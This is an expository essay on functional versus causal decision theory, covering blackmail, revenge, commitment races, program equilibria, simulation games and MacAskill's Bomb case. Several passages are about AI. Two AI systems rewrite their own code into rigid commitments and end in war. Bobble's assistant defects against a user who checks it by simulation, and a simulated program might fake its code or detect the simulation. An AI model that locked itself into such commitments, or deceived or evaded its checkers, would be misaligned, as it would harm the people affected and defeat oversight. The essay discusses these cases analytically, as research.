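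Bentham's Bulldog objects to a rule that counts correlations with other algorithms but ignores correlations with lesions. In the counterexample, an algorithm checks whether someone has a lesion and, if so, damages her health and makes her more likely to smoke. An agent following the rule would abstain from smoking because the correlation is now with an algorithm, although abstaining does her no more good than when the correlation was with a lesion.

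An updateless agent of this kind could also act oddly when the predictor bases its prediction on nationality. If her prior dates from before she knew her nationality, a policy of one-boxing may be evidence that she is Scottish. She might then one-box even though she now knows that she is English and that the box is empty.

A more modest repair keeps FDT's notion of dependence but requires the predictor to model only the part of the agent that makes the decision. A predictor may have no idea what a hitchhiker would draw if he handed her a pen, yet be sure that she would pay a driver. To predict that, he only needs to work through the same short comparison of costs and benefits that she will make. His rough model then contains the calculation that determines whether she pays.

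This is plausible for an agent with a settled way of making simple choices. It is less plausible for someone still torn between CDT and FDT, whose choice may depend on her mood or the last argument she heard. It also requires distinguishing predictions that model the agent's reasoning from generalisations about people. A driver who thinks that everyone pays their debts makes the same prediction whatever the hitchhiker's decision procedure would output.

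The table shows what an agent does in the ordinary version of Newcomb's problem under each proposal. In the third column, the predictor is a perceptive person with a rough model of the agent's reasoning.

| | Nationality, which she knows | Gene, which she can't observe | Rough model | Exact simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | both boxes | both boxes | both boxes | both boxes |
| FDT if only exact copies count | both boxes | both boxes | both boxes | one box |
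| FDT if rough models count | both boxes | both boxes | one box | one box |
| Pragmatic FDT | both boxes | both boxes | usually both | one box |
| Conditional version | depends on her prior | one box | one box | one box |

The proposals disagree most about the rough model, which is the closest of the four to how people usually predict each other.

### Reading faces

In Parfit's hitchhiker, the driver judges from a blush or tone of voice whether the hitchhiker believes his own promise to pay. The driver is therefore relying on the hitchhiker's own prediction of what he will do, and most people have some insight into how they make decisions.

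Let k be the probability that a hitchhiker is right about what she will do, and d the probability that the driver can tell whether she is sincere. He forecasts her act correctly if both of them are right or both are wrong, so his accuracy is

q = k × d + (1 − k) × (1 − d)

Suppose she is right about herself 80% of the time and he detects sincerity 65% of the time. He then predicts her correctly 0.52 + 0.07 = 59% of the time. These figures are invented, but they show that some of FDT's recommendations require much more accurate prediction than others. Paying the driver requires an accuracy of only 50.03%, so an FDT agent still pays. Retaliation in the earlier example requires 60%, so she doesn't retaliate. She also doesn't refuse mechanical blackmail, because refusers would have to receive the threat less than a thousandth as often as payers.

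Even this overstates the case for revenge. A driver can ask the hitchhiker for a promise and watch her face as she gives it, but an attacker seldom questions his victim beforehand. He is more likely to judge her by her size, her friends or what he has heard about people like her, and these may have nothing to do with how she would decide to respond.

Some people look honest because of the shape of their features, whether or not they are. If the driver trusts such a face, his prediction is like one based on a gene, and FDT gives the hitchhiker no reason to pay him.

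People also can't always adopt the policy that FDT recommends. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* points out that a hitchhiker may be unable to look trustworthy at will. She might do better to dwell on her gratitude until she is genuinely willing to pay. If she does this before the driver decides, it can cause him to help her, so a causal decision theorist would advise it too.

### What repeated dealings explain

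MacAskill thinks that CDT can explain much of the appeal of FDT once it is used to assess characters as well as acts. On this view, which he calls global CDT, defecting in a prisoner's dilemma may be the right act even though a cooperator is the right sort of person to be. He says a cooperator might do better because she may face the dilemma repeatedly, because her past behaviour may determine whether she gets further chances to cooperate, or because others may be able to tell what she is like without seeing how she acts in such dilemmas. He thinks the same holds for blackmail and for Parfit's hitchhiker.

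If she will face the dilemma again and others will treat her according to what she does now, even a CDT agent has a reason to cooperate. Suppose a hitchhiker has a 1% chance of being stranded again, and that keeping the money would make future drivers 20 percentage points more likely to leave her. Keeping it then costs her an expected

0.01 × 0.2 × $1,000,000 = $2,000

which is more than the $1,000 she would save. CDT therefore recommends that she pay the driver, even though the rescue is over.

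Revenge can work in the same way. Suppose the victim of an attack expects to meet ten more potential attackers, all of whom will hear how she responds. Each has a 30% chance of attacking if she never strikes back, and a 10% chance if she strikes back now and after any later attack. Her expected losses from this point on are

Let every attack pass: 10 × 0.3 × 100 = 300

Strike back each time: 50 + 10 × 0.1 × 150 = 200

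The 50 is what an agent loses by retaliating for the attack that has already happened. A CDT agent can accept that loss because retaliating prevents later attacks, as long as she will still have reason to strike back when they come. At her last encounter she has no such reason. If everyone knows which encounter is the last, no one will expect her to retaliate then, so retaliating at the one before won't deter anyone either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier encounter, back to the first. In ordinary life, people rarely know which encounter will be their last.

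An agent that takes revenge to protect its reputation strikes back at a different set of attackers than an agent that follows FDT. The table shows which theories can recommend striking back when the numbers are favourable.

| | Others will hear of her response | Nobody will hear of it |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker acted on a forecast of her response | CDT and FDT | FDT only |
| The attacker would have attacked anyway | CDT and FDT | neither |

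A victim concerned about her reputation has reason to retaliate even against someone who chose her at random, because the people watching may not know or care why he attacked. Under FDT, she has a further reason only if the attacker acted on a forecast of her response, and that reason changes what she should do only if she has no reputation to protect. Anger doesn't seem to follow these distinctions, and someone furious enough might retaliate in all four cases.

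People's willingness to repay strangers they will never meet again, or to take revenge when nobody is watching, is therefore weak evidence for FDT. Conscience, anger, or habits formed among people who do meet again could produce the same behaviour. Distinguishing FDT from these explanations would require a case with no future dealings and no feelings of obligation, in which the other party could still tell how the agent would decide. Such cases are probably uncommon among people.

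FDT doesn't imply that an agent should never give in to pressure, because much of the pressure people face would come however they were expected to respond. For example, a tax office that fines everybody who pays late doesn't predict whether a particular person will refuse to pay the fine. Refusing won't prevent the fine and will probably lead to a larger one, so an FDT agent pays.

When her opponents do predict her behavior, a policy of never yielding protects her only if they can detect it and respond by leaving her alone. Police who expect a suspect to resist may instead bring more officers. The policy then gets her treated worse, so FDT recommends against it.

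## What happens when both parties can predict each other?

In the calculations for blackmail and retaliation, the other party's response to each policy was fixed. An attacker struck with probability r if the victim would retaliate and n if she wouldn't, so she only had to compare two policies. But the attacker can also choose a policy. If each can predict the other, r and n depend on the attacker's policy, which he may choose to influence the victim's.

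Suppose he gains 20 by attacking if she doesn't retaliate and loses 80 if she does. Her losses are the same as before. Each cell lists her payoff first, then his.

| | He attacks | He leaves her alone |
|---|---|---|
| She would retaliate | −150, −80 | 0, 0 |
| She would let it pass | −100, 20 | 0, 0 |

Two outcomes are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither party could do better by changing only their own policy. In one, the target is ready to retaliate, so the potential attacker leaves her alone. In the other, he attacks no matter what he expects her to do, so she doesn't retaliate, because that would only add to her losses.

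Game theorists usually dismiss the equilibrium in which the victim deters the attacker, because she would have no reason to strike back once he had attacked. An updateless victim would strike back anyway, so she can hope for that equilibrium. But an updateless attacker can commit to attacking no matter what, expecting her to foresee this and give up retaliating. If both are equally resolute, he attacks, she retaliates, and each gets the worst payoff in the table.

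Bargaining raises the same difficulty. Two people can divide $10 if they agree on how. Each names the least she will accept, and if the two amounts total more than $10, neither gets anything. An FDT agent might reason that if her procedure returned "refuse less than $7", the other would foresee this and settle for $3, which is better for her than asking for $5. The other bargainer reasons the same way, so both refuse less than $7 and get nothing.

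Each bargainer assumed the other's demand would adjust to her own. FDT can't settle who was wrong, because it starts from a graph of what depends on what, and the bargainers disagree about that graph. Exact copies avoid the problem, as in the twin prisoner's dilemma. Each compares both demanding 7, which yields nothing, with both demanding 5, and demands 5. The problem arises when the bargainers reason differently, or when their situations differ enough that an equal split isn't obvious.

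### The commitment race

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, explains why agents in this position might hurry to commit. He considers agents who choose entirely by the expected consequences of their acts and don't care how their options came about. He calls them bullies because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and cowards because they give in to credible threats. Among such agents, whoever commits first can dictate terms. In the game of Chicken, for example, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver wins by throwing out his steering wheel while the other can still see him do it.

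Which party counts as committing first depends on what each had learned about the other when committing, not on who committed earlier in time. If one party commits before learning anything about the other's policy, his policy can't have influenced hers, but hers may influence his once he learns of it. Becoming updateless amounts to making a great many commitments at once, so an agent has a reason to do it early, before she has thought much about what those commitments should be.

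A simple model shows how strong the temptation is. Let each bargainer either commit at once to refusing less than 7, or wait and see what the other has done. If one commits and the other waits, they get 7 and 3. If both wait, they get 5 each, and if both commit, they get nothing. Let x be the probability that the other commits. Then

Commit: 7 × (1 − x)

Wait: 3x + 5 × (1 − x)

so committing is better whenever x is below 40%. If each commits with exactly that probability, neither can gain by changing, and each expects $4.20. They would have had $5 each if both had waited. They now end up with nothing 16% of the time.

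Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that think briefly about game theory and then rewrite themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. They have slightly different ideas of what counts as bullying. Years later they meet, and their commitments lock them into all-out war.

Kokotajlo argues that the parties may fail to foresee this and choose better commitments, because the pressure to commit early makes them choose while they know less. As a group, they would do better if everyone learned more first, but each gains by committing sooner. Ruinous threats are fairly rare among people, but he thinks this gives limited comfort about AI systems, which could bind themselves permanently by altering their code and might care less about their reputations. He isn't certain that the problem is a big one.

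A party can resist pressure from the other by not finding out what he will do. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an April 2025 forum post about artificial superintelligence, proposed that each side refrain from simulating the other before making its own commitment. Within days, its author added a notice about a potentially fatal flaw. He now hopes only that his scheme would stop a small overlap between the two sides' commitments from escalating into disaster. Refusing to predict the other party does protect a bargainer from manipulation, but if both bargainers refuse, they might both demand 7.

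Another proposal is a compulsory delay. Each party announces a commitment, then confirms or withdraws it at the end of a waiting period, after seeing what others have announced. Only then does it become binding. If both parties demanded 7, they would find out before the demands did any harm. But each would want to be the one who confirms while the other withdraws, which would create a new race. The delay also wouldn't constrain an opponent who bound himself before anyone proposed it.

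### Programs that read each other

The parties can avoid a race if each can make her policy depend on the other's. Game theorists have studied this possibility since the 1980s by supposing that players submit computer programs to play for them, and that each program can read the other's code before it acts. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz called a Nash equilibrium between such programs a program equilibrium.

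In a prisoner's dilemma, each player might get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose both players submit a program that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and otherwise defects. Both programs then cooperate, and each player gets 3. A player who submitted any other program would face a defector and get at most 1, so neither player has a reason to switch.

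The drawback is that the programs cooperate only if they are exact copies. Interviewed by Filan (2026) in episode 49 of the podcast AXRP, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld points out that an extra space in one of the programs would make both defect. Looser tests of the text are easy to exploit. In an early tournament, as he recalls, many programs searched their opponents' code for particular words, and the winner contained those words but defected anyway.

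It would be better for a program to respond to what the other program does than to how its code is written. The obvious way is to simulate the other program and copy its choice. But if both programs do this, the first simulates the second simulating the first, and so on forever, so neither ever chooses.

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) breaks the regress with a small random chance of stopping. Its program cooperates with probability ε. Otherwise it simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move. When two of these programs meet, one may simulate the other, which may simulate the first, and so on, but eventually a simulated program stops and cooperates. Each program above it copies the one directly below, so both real programs cooperate. The average number of nested simulations is (1 − ε)/ε, which is 2 if ε is one third and 99 if it is 1%.

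Someone who submits a program that always defects gets 5 when her opponent cooperates outright and 1 when it copies her:

5ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 4ε

This is no better than the 3 she would get by cooperating as long as ε is at most one half. But an opponent can do better by randomising. If ε is one half and she cooperates on the toss of a coin, Oesterheld's program cooperates with her 75% of the time, and she expects 3.125. In general, an opponent who cooperates with probability p expects

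1 + 4ε + (3 − 5ε)p − (1 − ε)p²

which is highest at p = 1 only if ε is at most one third. So with these payoffs, cooperation is fully stable only up to that lower limit. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, gives a limit of two thirds, but for a game that pays a lone defector 4, where randomising brings no extra advantage.

Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. Copying a defection is a form of retaliation, but unlike the victim taking revenge, the program can retaliate against a defection it predicts, without having suffered one first. It also loses nothing by retaliating, because it gets 1 for defecting against a defector and 0 for cooperating. It makes its sacrifice when the opponent cooperates, because it then cooperates too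 and gives up the 5 it could have got by defecting. In that respect its policy is more like paying the driver than like revenge.

### Cooperating by proof

A program can also try to prove what its opponent will do. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes a program that cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects.

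When two such programs meet, each seems to be waiting for the other. Löb's theorem shows that they nevertheless cooperate. It states that if a system of arithmetic can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. Let P be the statement that both programs cooperate. If P had a proof, both programs would find it and cooperate, so P would be true. The system can prove this implication from the programs' code, so by the theorem it can also prove P. Both programs therefore find a proof of P and cooperate.

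Programs of this kind cooperate with a wider range of partners than copy-checkers do. Oesterheld shows that his simulating program and several proof-searching ones all cooperate with one another, whereas a copy-checker defects against all of them. In practice, however, it may be impossible to prove anything useful about an opponent such as a large neural network. Simulation doesn't require understanding the opponent, but *A failed solution to open-source game theory* says that it can take a long time.

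If checking lowers a player's payoff even slightly, two checkers are no longer in equilibrium. A player who expects to meet a program that checks can avoid that loss by submitting one that cooperates unconditionally. But the best reply to an unconditional cooperator is to defect. There can still be a stable mixture in which some players check and others don't, as long as checking lowers payoffs only a little.

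None of this depends on accepting FDT. CDT also recommends submitting a program that cooperates conditionally, because submitting a program is a precommitment. FDT matters when the agent is herself the program and must decide, as she runs, whether to do what a good program in her place would do.

### Many equilibria, some of them unfair

The threat of defection can sustain many outcomes besides mutual cooperation. Suppose the first player proposes a plan in which she defects half the time and the second player always cooperates, and each program defects if the other departs from the plan. She expects 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 5 = 4, and he expects 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5. The plan is unfair, but it is an equilibrium because he would get at most 1 by submitting any other program.

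Tennenholtz proved that this is true in general. A program equilibrium can give players any combination of average payoffs that they could produce by independent choices, as long as each player gets at least what she could secure against opponents trying to minimize her payoff. Such results, called folk theorems, show that agents who can read each other need not end in mutual defection, but they don't determine which of the many equilibria the agents will choose. The first player prefers the plan that gives her 4 and the second prefers its mirror image, so each would again like to commit first, now by publishing a program before the other does in order to choose the equilibrium.

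Retaliation is harder to organise among three players, because a reprisal can look like an offence. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) give an example in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. Players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives all three players 3, or defect, which gives the defector 8 and the others nothing. Player 1 can take 3 from either of them and give it to the other. If all cooperate, each gets 6. If player 2 defects and only player 1 punishes him, he still gets 8. Player 3 must also defect to make player 2's defection unprofitable, which reduces player 2's payoff to 5.

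Suppose that player 1 simulates player 2 and sees him defect. He may be defecting unprovoked, or he may be punishing player 3 after simulating her and seeing her defect, so player 1 can't tell which of them to punish. She can't simply simulate both, because if every program simulates two others, the number of simulations can grow without limit.

Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. The sequence determines how many levels of simulation to run, and each program can work through the same history of who did what at each level. With shared randomness, simulating programs can reach any feasible outcome that leaves each player strictly better off than her opponents could force her to be. Cooper and colleagues prove that without shared randomness, simulation can't achieve everything that copy-checking can.

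### When only one party can look

In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023), Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer asked what happens when one party can pay to simulate the other. In their main example, Alice considers letting an AI assistant from a company called Bobble manage her $100,000 in savings. If she trusts it and it cooperates, she and Bobble gain $25,000 each. If she trusts it and it defects, she loses her savings and Bobble gains $150,000. She expects it to defect, so she declines and neither gains anything.

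Suppose Alice can pay $7,000 to find out by simulation what Bobble's assistant will do. There is now an equilibrium in which the assistant defects only 7% of the time. Alice simulates it five times in six and otherwise trusts it without checking. On average, she gains $16,250 and Bobble gains $25,000. If simulation becomes cheaper, the assistant defects less often, but Alice still simulates it five times in six, because that rate makes defecting no better for Bobble than cooperating.

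Kovařík and colleagues prove that when lack of trust in the simulated party is the only obstacle to cooperation, simulation makes possible an outcome that is better for both parties, provided it takes few enough resources. They assume that the simulator always does what is best for her given what she has seen. She therefore never carries out a reprisal that would leave her worse off, and the benefits come entirely from rewarding good behaviour.

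That assumption also explains why simulation can harm the person who uses it. In one game, she chooses up or down and he chooses left or right. The payoffs, hers first, are these:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Without simulation, the equilibrium is for her to choose down and him to choose left, which gives her 2. If he expects her to simulate him, he chooses right, because he knows she will see this and choose up. She then gets 1 and he gets 2. He can commit first because she can foresee his choice. The same thing happens in Chicken, where a driver who can foresee that the other won't swerve has to swerve herself.

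Simulation can be bad for both parties when they need privacy. Suppose two people could start a profitable business, and one of them would then protect his earnings with a password. If his partner can simulate him, she can learn the password and steal the money, so he declines to start the business. In a zero-sum game, where one party's gain is the other's loss, simulation can help only the simulator. In every case, the simulated party might supply false code, change it afterwards, or notice that it is in a simulation.

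### Simulations inside simulations

Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, let both parties watch the same simulation of their encounter before they choose. If the simulated pair see no simulation of their own, this doesn't lead the real players to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. Having watched a simulation, the real players know that they are real and that nobody will react to what they do next, so they defect.

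The result changes if the simulated players also watch a simulation, in which the players watch another, and so on. To end the chain, there is a small chance, say 1%, at each level that the device stops instead of starting a new one. The pair at the deepest level choose without watching a simulation, the pair above watch them and choose, and so on up to the real players. Only the real players' choices affect the payoffs, but no player can tell whether she is real.

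Let both players cooperate unless they have seen somebody defect at a lower level. If p is the chance that the device runs a simulation, a player who is about to choose has a probability of 1 − p of being real. By defecting, she gets 5 if she is real. If she isn't, everyone above her sees the defection and defects, and the real players get 1. She therefore expects

5 × (1 − p) + 1 × p = 5 − 4p

which is no better than 3 as long as p is at least one half. At 99%, defecting is worth only 1.04.

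This is the same calculation as for a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each round is followed by another with probability p. Kovarik and colleagues prove that the two situations are equivalent in every game, with the deepest simulation as the first round. They also observe that the reason to cooperate doesn't depend on a disputed view of Newcomb's problem, because a simulated player's act causes the players above her to respond. A CDT agent who can't tell whether she is real therefore has a reason to cooperate too.

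Because of this equivalence, the unfair equilibria of repeated games also exist here. One player can insist on defecting while the other cooperates whenever the number of lower levels is a multiple of ten. She can threaten to defect at every later level if he objects. With a 1% chance of refusal, he expects about 2.7 under this arrangement and she expects about 3.2. Permanent defection would leave him with 1, so he does better to accept. Kovarik and colleagues expect the device to do more good than harm in practice, since players would probably use it only by mutual consent and anyone who expected to lose from it could decline.

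### Refusing unfair offers some of the time

Yudkowsky doubts that sensible agents would enter a commitment race. He thinks a race is worth winning only against someone who gives in to whoever commits first, and that an agent can avoid giving in this way without starting a war.

The ultimatum game illustrates his proposal. A proposer suggests how to divide $12, and a responder accepts or refuses. If she refuses, both get nothing. A CDT agent who will never meet the proposer again accepts any positive sum, so a proposer who knows this can keep $11. The responder could protect herself by refusing everything below $6, but then she gets nothing whenever someone offers less, even by honest mistake.

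Yudkowsky's responder accepts unfair offers often enough to benefit from them, but not often enough for the proposer to gain by making them. If she thinks it is fair for him to keep $6 and he tries to keep $8, she accepts with a probability slightly below 6/8. His expected payoff is then slightly less than $8 × 6/8 = $6, which he could have had for certain by making a fair offer.

| Proposer keeps | She is offered | She accepts with a probability just below | She expects about |
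|---|---|---|---|
| $7 | $5 | 86% | $4.29 |
| $8 | $4 | 75% | $3.00 |
| $9 | $3 | 67% | $2.00 |
| $10 | $2 | 60% | $1.20 |

The responder subtracts a slightly larger margin for greedier offers, so that the proposer always loses a little more by asking for more. She doesn't need to punish him further, because he already has no reason to make a greedy offer.

When a clash would be disastrous, the same rule has her give in nearly every time. Suppose that in Chicken both drivers lose 100 if they crash and get 0 if both swerve, while a driver who swerves alone loses 1 and the other gains 5. They could toss a coin to decide who swerves, for an expected gain of 2 each. If he has thrown out his steering wheel, she swerves with a probability just below 97.1%, so he expects slightly less than he would from the coin toss. She expects to lose about 3.8, which is far less than the 100 she would lose by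 never swerving but more than the 1 she would lose by always swerving.

Yudkowsky's responder follows the rule without asking how the proposer came to make his offer. In the blackmail cases, by contrast, an FDT agent gave in to someone who would have threatened her regardless, and had to find out why a baron had bound himself. The responder refuses an offer of $4 a quarter of the time, even from a machine that can't offer anything else. This costs her $1 on average, but it means nobody gains by turning himself into such a machine before meeting her.

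When the responder refuses, she still gives up $4 and gets nothing in return, just as the victim loses by striking back. Anyone who thinks the victim should not retaliate will also think the responder should take the money.

### When the parties disagree about what is fair

The rule needs a standard of fairness, and the two parties may have different ones. Suppose the proposer believes he deserves $7 of the $12. The responder thinks he deserves $6, so she accepts just under 86% of the time. They lose the whole sum about one time in seven, which is much better than losing it every time.

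Larger disagreements waste more money. The two bargainers who each insisted on $7 of the $10 would think that the other deserved only $3. If one of them proposes to keep $7, the other accepts just under 3/7 of the time, so the proposer expects about $3 and the responder about $1.29. On average they waste more than half the money, but each still does better than when both absolutely refused to take less than $7 and got nothing.

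Reasonable people can disagree even when they know all the facts. The two AI systems that Kokotajlo imagined going to war each followed a different well-known formula for dividing gains. The Nash bargaining solution picks the division that maximises the product of the two parties' gains. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

Suppose Ann and Ben are to divide $10, and Ben has no use for more than $5. The Nash solution maximizes the product of their gains, so it gives each of them $5. Ann could gain at most $10 and Ben at most $5, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution divides the money in that ratio, giving her $6.67 and him $3.33. If Ann proposes this split and Ben follows the Nash solution, he accepts just under 75% of the time, and they lose about a quarter of the money on average.

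An agent might deliberately adopt a greedy standard to get a larger share. If a responder thinks she deserves $8 of the $12, a proposer who wants the most money will offer her $8, because if he tries to keep more than $4, her rule leaves him with less than $4 on average. A proposer with his own standard can defend himself in the same way. If he thinks $6 is fair and she won't take less than $8, he offers her $8 with a probability just below 6/8 and otherwise offers less, so her expected share is below $6. When both parties follow the rule, neither can raise their own expected share above what the other considers fair.

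This removes the gain from greed only if the other party has already settled on a standard that doesn't bend. An agent who expects others to adapt can still try to fix a greedy standard before they have fixed theirs, and if two agents do this, their standards clash. A party committed to a greedy standard won't return to a fair offer just because it would now leave him better off. His commitment may have been reasonable even if it turned out badly with this particular opponent, because he expected to gain from it on average. Yudkowsky concedes that he has described what a solution should look like without deriving one from first principles. Dai, who has thought about the problem on and off since 2009, doesn't know how to turn the rule for this one game into a general decision theory.

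### Making a clash less costly

The parties may find it easier to agree on what happens if bargaining fails than on the bargain itself. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to their arrangements that leaves each party at least as well off as without it, however the bargaining would have gone. For example, two bargainers dividing $10 might agree that each gets $1 instead of nothing if their demands clash, without having to settle which division is fair.

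However, making a clash less damaging may encourage the bargainers to take more risks. In the model of the commitment race, each committed to refusing less than $7 with a probability of 40%, and each expected $4.20. If they still commit 40% of the time under the new arrangement, each expects $4.36. But if the other bargainer commits with probability x, committing is now worth 7 − 6x dollars instead of 7 − 7x, so it is the better choice until x reaches 50%. At that point their demands clash 25% of the time instead of 16%, and each expects only $4.

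The arrangement is therefore safe only if it leaves the bargainers' demands unchanged. They might send representatives with orders to negotiate as though a clash would still leave both with nothing, and to claim the $1 only after a clash. Each bargainer would want to verify that the other had given the same orders, which is possible if the representatives are programs that both can read. They also have to make the arrangement before either commits to an all-out fight, since that commitment may rule it out.

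## Is it rational to accept a loss that can no longer do any good?

Critics of functional decision theory can agree that an agent benefits from being someone who keeps her word, refuses blackmail or retaliates. They deny that this makes every act required by such a policy rational. Sometimes the policy requires an act that leaves her worse off and comes too late to bring about any of the benefits that made the policy worth having. The critics say she should then depart from the policy if she can.

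Parfit calls this rational irrationality. His captive was rational to turn himself into someone who ignores threats, but irrational to ignore the threat that killed him over a coconut. Gauthier had come to hold that the captive should act on his disposition only while he has reason to think that acquiring it made his life go better. *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (Parfit 2001) answers him by changing the story. In the new version, the disposition once saved the captive's life, and a rescue party has just landed, so he will soon be free if he hands over the coconut. The disposition has done him more good than harm even if it kills him today, so by Gauthier's test he should refuse. Parfit thinks it would plainly be irrational for him to bring about his own death now.

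An FDT captive would probably hand over the coconut too. With rescuers on the beach, a policy of yielding would lose him one coconut rather than his freedom for life. Suppose yielding would make a threat certain. By the condition for blackmail, he should then refuse only if the chance that the bomber would threaten someone who would refuse is less than the value of a coconut divided by the value of his life. If his life is worth a million coconuts to him, that chance must be below one in a million. When it is, FDT recommends refusing, and Parfit's objection applies in full.

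Parfit also changes the story of the man who takes a drug to make himself immune to a robber's threats. In his version, the robber sees the man take the drug and knows what it does, so the man's mad behaviour, such as burning his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them, serves no purpose. On Gauthier's view, this behaviour is rational because it comes from a useful disposition. Parfit replies that a good policy needs only the disposition, and that the acts are "merely the unwelcome side-effects".

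An FDT agent can agree with Parfit about the manuscripts. The robber leaves because he saw the drug, and that does not depend on what the man's decision procedure outputs when he picks up a match. The hitchhiker's payment is harder to dismiss as a side effect, because the driver was predicting the payment itself.

### The toxin puzzle

In Kavka's toxin puzzle, a billionaire will pay an agent a million dollars if she intends at midnight to drink an unpleasant toxin the next afternoon (Somers 2010, *Kavka's toxin puzzle*, quoting the original 1983 statement). The payment depends only on her intention, and the money will be in her account hours before the time comes to drink. Suppose she would give $10,000 to avoid the day of illness the toxin causes.

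| | She intends to drink at midnight | She doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| She drinks | $990,000 | −$10,000 |
| She doesn't drink | $1,000,000 | $0 |

The million dollars gives her a reason to intend to drink the toxin, but she has no reason to actually drink it. If she could form intentions at will, she could intend to drink it, collect the money and pour the toxin away. But at midnight she can foresee that she will have no reason to drink it in the afternoon, and Kavka concludes that a rational person who knows this cannot intend to drink it. Promising herself that she will drink it doesn't help, because she can release herself from the promise as soon as the money arrives.

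As before, FDT recommends drinking only if the billionaire's reading of her intention depends on what she would do in the afternoon. With these sums, a policy of drinking must raise the probability of payment by more than one percentage point. If he detects a state of mind that is just as common among people who later change their minds, the payment doesn't depend on whether she drinks, and she should not drink the toxin.

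Parfit and Kavka would say that even if his reading depends on what she would do, her reason for adopting the policy of drinking is not a reason to drink. The money is already in the bank, and drinking would only make her ill.

### Bomb

A day's illness for a million dollars still looks like a good trade, but in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill describes a case where the loss is horrible and the possible saving is trivial.

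An agent must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Left holds a live bomb, and if she takes it she will certainly burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor ran a simulation of her to find out which box she would choose, and put a bomb in Left if and only if the simulation chose Right. The predictor errs only once in a trillion trillion cases. She learns from a note that the prediction was Right, so the bomb is in Left. She has a happy life, is the last person in the universe, and knows that she will never meet another agent or face another predicted choice.

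Under CDT and EDT, she pays the $100. Under FDT, as MacAskill reads it, she takes Left, because if her procedure returned "Left", the simulation would have returned it too, so there would be no bomb and she would save $100. He considers this recommendation worse than any of the odd ones CDT or EDT gives.

MacAskill thinks FDT violates the principle of *Guaranteed Payoffs*. Under this principle, an agent who is certain of the state of the world and the utility of each act should choose the act with the highest utility. He argues that nobody needs a theory of expected utility to work out what to do in such a case.

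One objection is that a careful reasoner is never completely certain of anything about the world. MacAskill replies that an agent is certain of whatever counts as her evidence, and that a similar principle could cover near-certainty.

Guaranteed Payoffs is weaker than the principle behind two-boxing. Schwarz, in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, states roughly that you should not choose an act if you know that some identifiable alternative would leave you better off. A one-boxer in front of a closed box violates this second principle, because she knows that taking both boxes would bring her $1,000 more, but she doesn't violate Guaranteed Payoffs, because she doesn't know what the closed box holds. An evidential decision theorist can therefore use Guaranteed Payoffs against FDT without giving up the million.

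### The value of taking Left, before the prediction

Let B be how bad burning to death is for the agent, in dollars. If she would take Right on seeing a bomb, she nearly always sees one and pays $100. On the rare occasions when the predictor gets her wrong, there is no bomb and she can take Left for nothing. If she would take Left even on seeing a bomb, she almost never sees one. Her expected losses are

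Would take Right: (1 − 10⁻²⁴) × $100, or almost exactly $100

Would take Left: 10⁻²⁴ × B

Taking Left is the better policy unless burning to death is worse than losing about $10²⁶, which is roughly a trillion years of the world's present economic output. Anyone who drives across town to save $100 accepts a far greater risk of burning to death than one in a trillion trillion, so before the prediction is made, most people should prefer the policy of taking Left.

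The result depends on the agent having no doubt about the error rate. Suppose she values not burning at $1 billion and thinks there is some chance that the story about the predictor is false. If it is false, Left holds a bomb half the time, whatever she would do. Left is then the better policy only if the chance that the story is false is below about one in five million. An FDT agent with more doubt than that should take Right. MacAskill can stipulate that the agent has no such doubts, but then Bomb tests FDT only for an agent far more confident in a predictor than anyone has reason to be.

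The case troubles updateless decision theory only if the simulated agent, like the real one, saw a bomb. A reader points out in the comments on MacAskill's article that if the simulated agent saw no bomb, the prediction depended on what she does when Left is safe, and she obviously takes Left then. A bomb can then only mean that the predictor erred. What she does on seeing one had no effect on the prediction, so the theory recommends Right.

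But then the agent can't tell whether she is the real person or the simulation. If she cares only about herself, she may reason that if she is the simulation, she will end as soon as she chooses, so her choice can't matter to her, but if she is the real person, she will burn if she takes Left. She should therefore take Right. UDT does not allow for this kind of selfishness, because its agent ranks whole histories of the world without marking anyone in them as "me". A UDT agent would choose Left in the simulation to save the real person $100. The reader thinks this may be acceptable in designing an AI, but that humans plausibly do have the selfish values that UDT rules out.

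### Looking at the bomb

Even if we grant the doubtful details and the arithmetic, the agent standing in front of the boxes can accept that Left was the better policy and still ask why that is a reason to take Left now. That policy saves $100 when Left is empty, and she can see that it isn't. The chance of ending up in her situation was one in a trillion trillion, but she is already in it and has to choose between paying $100 and burning to death.

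Nobody else gains by her death, and she has no reputation to protect or later predictor to impress. The calculation shows what kind of agent she should have wanted to be, which causal decision theorists don't deny. To justify the act itself, FDT needs the further claim that she should keep choosing by that calculation after she has seen the bomb.

### Schwarz's cases

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz makes the same objection with a smaller demand. A blackmailer threatens to expose an indiscretion, which would ruin the victim, unless he makes a single payment of $1. Schwarz thinks the victim would be insane not to pay. FDT recommends refusing because refusers rarely receive such threats, but Schwarz objects that "not being blackmailed isn't on the table" for this victim, who has already been threatened.

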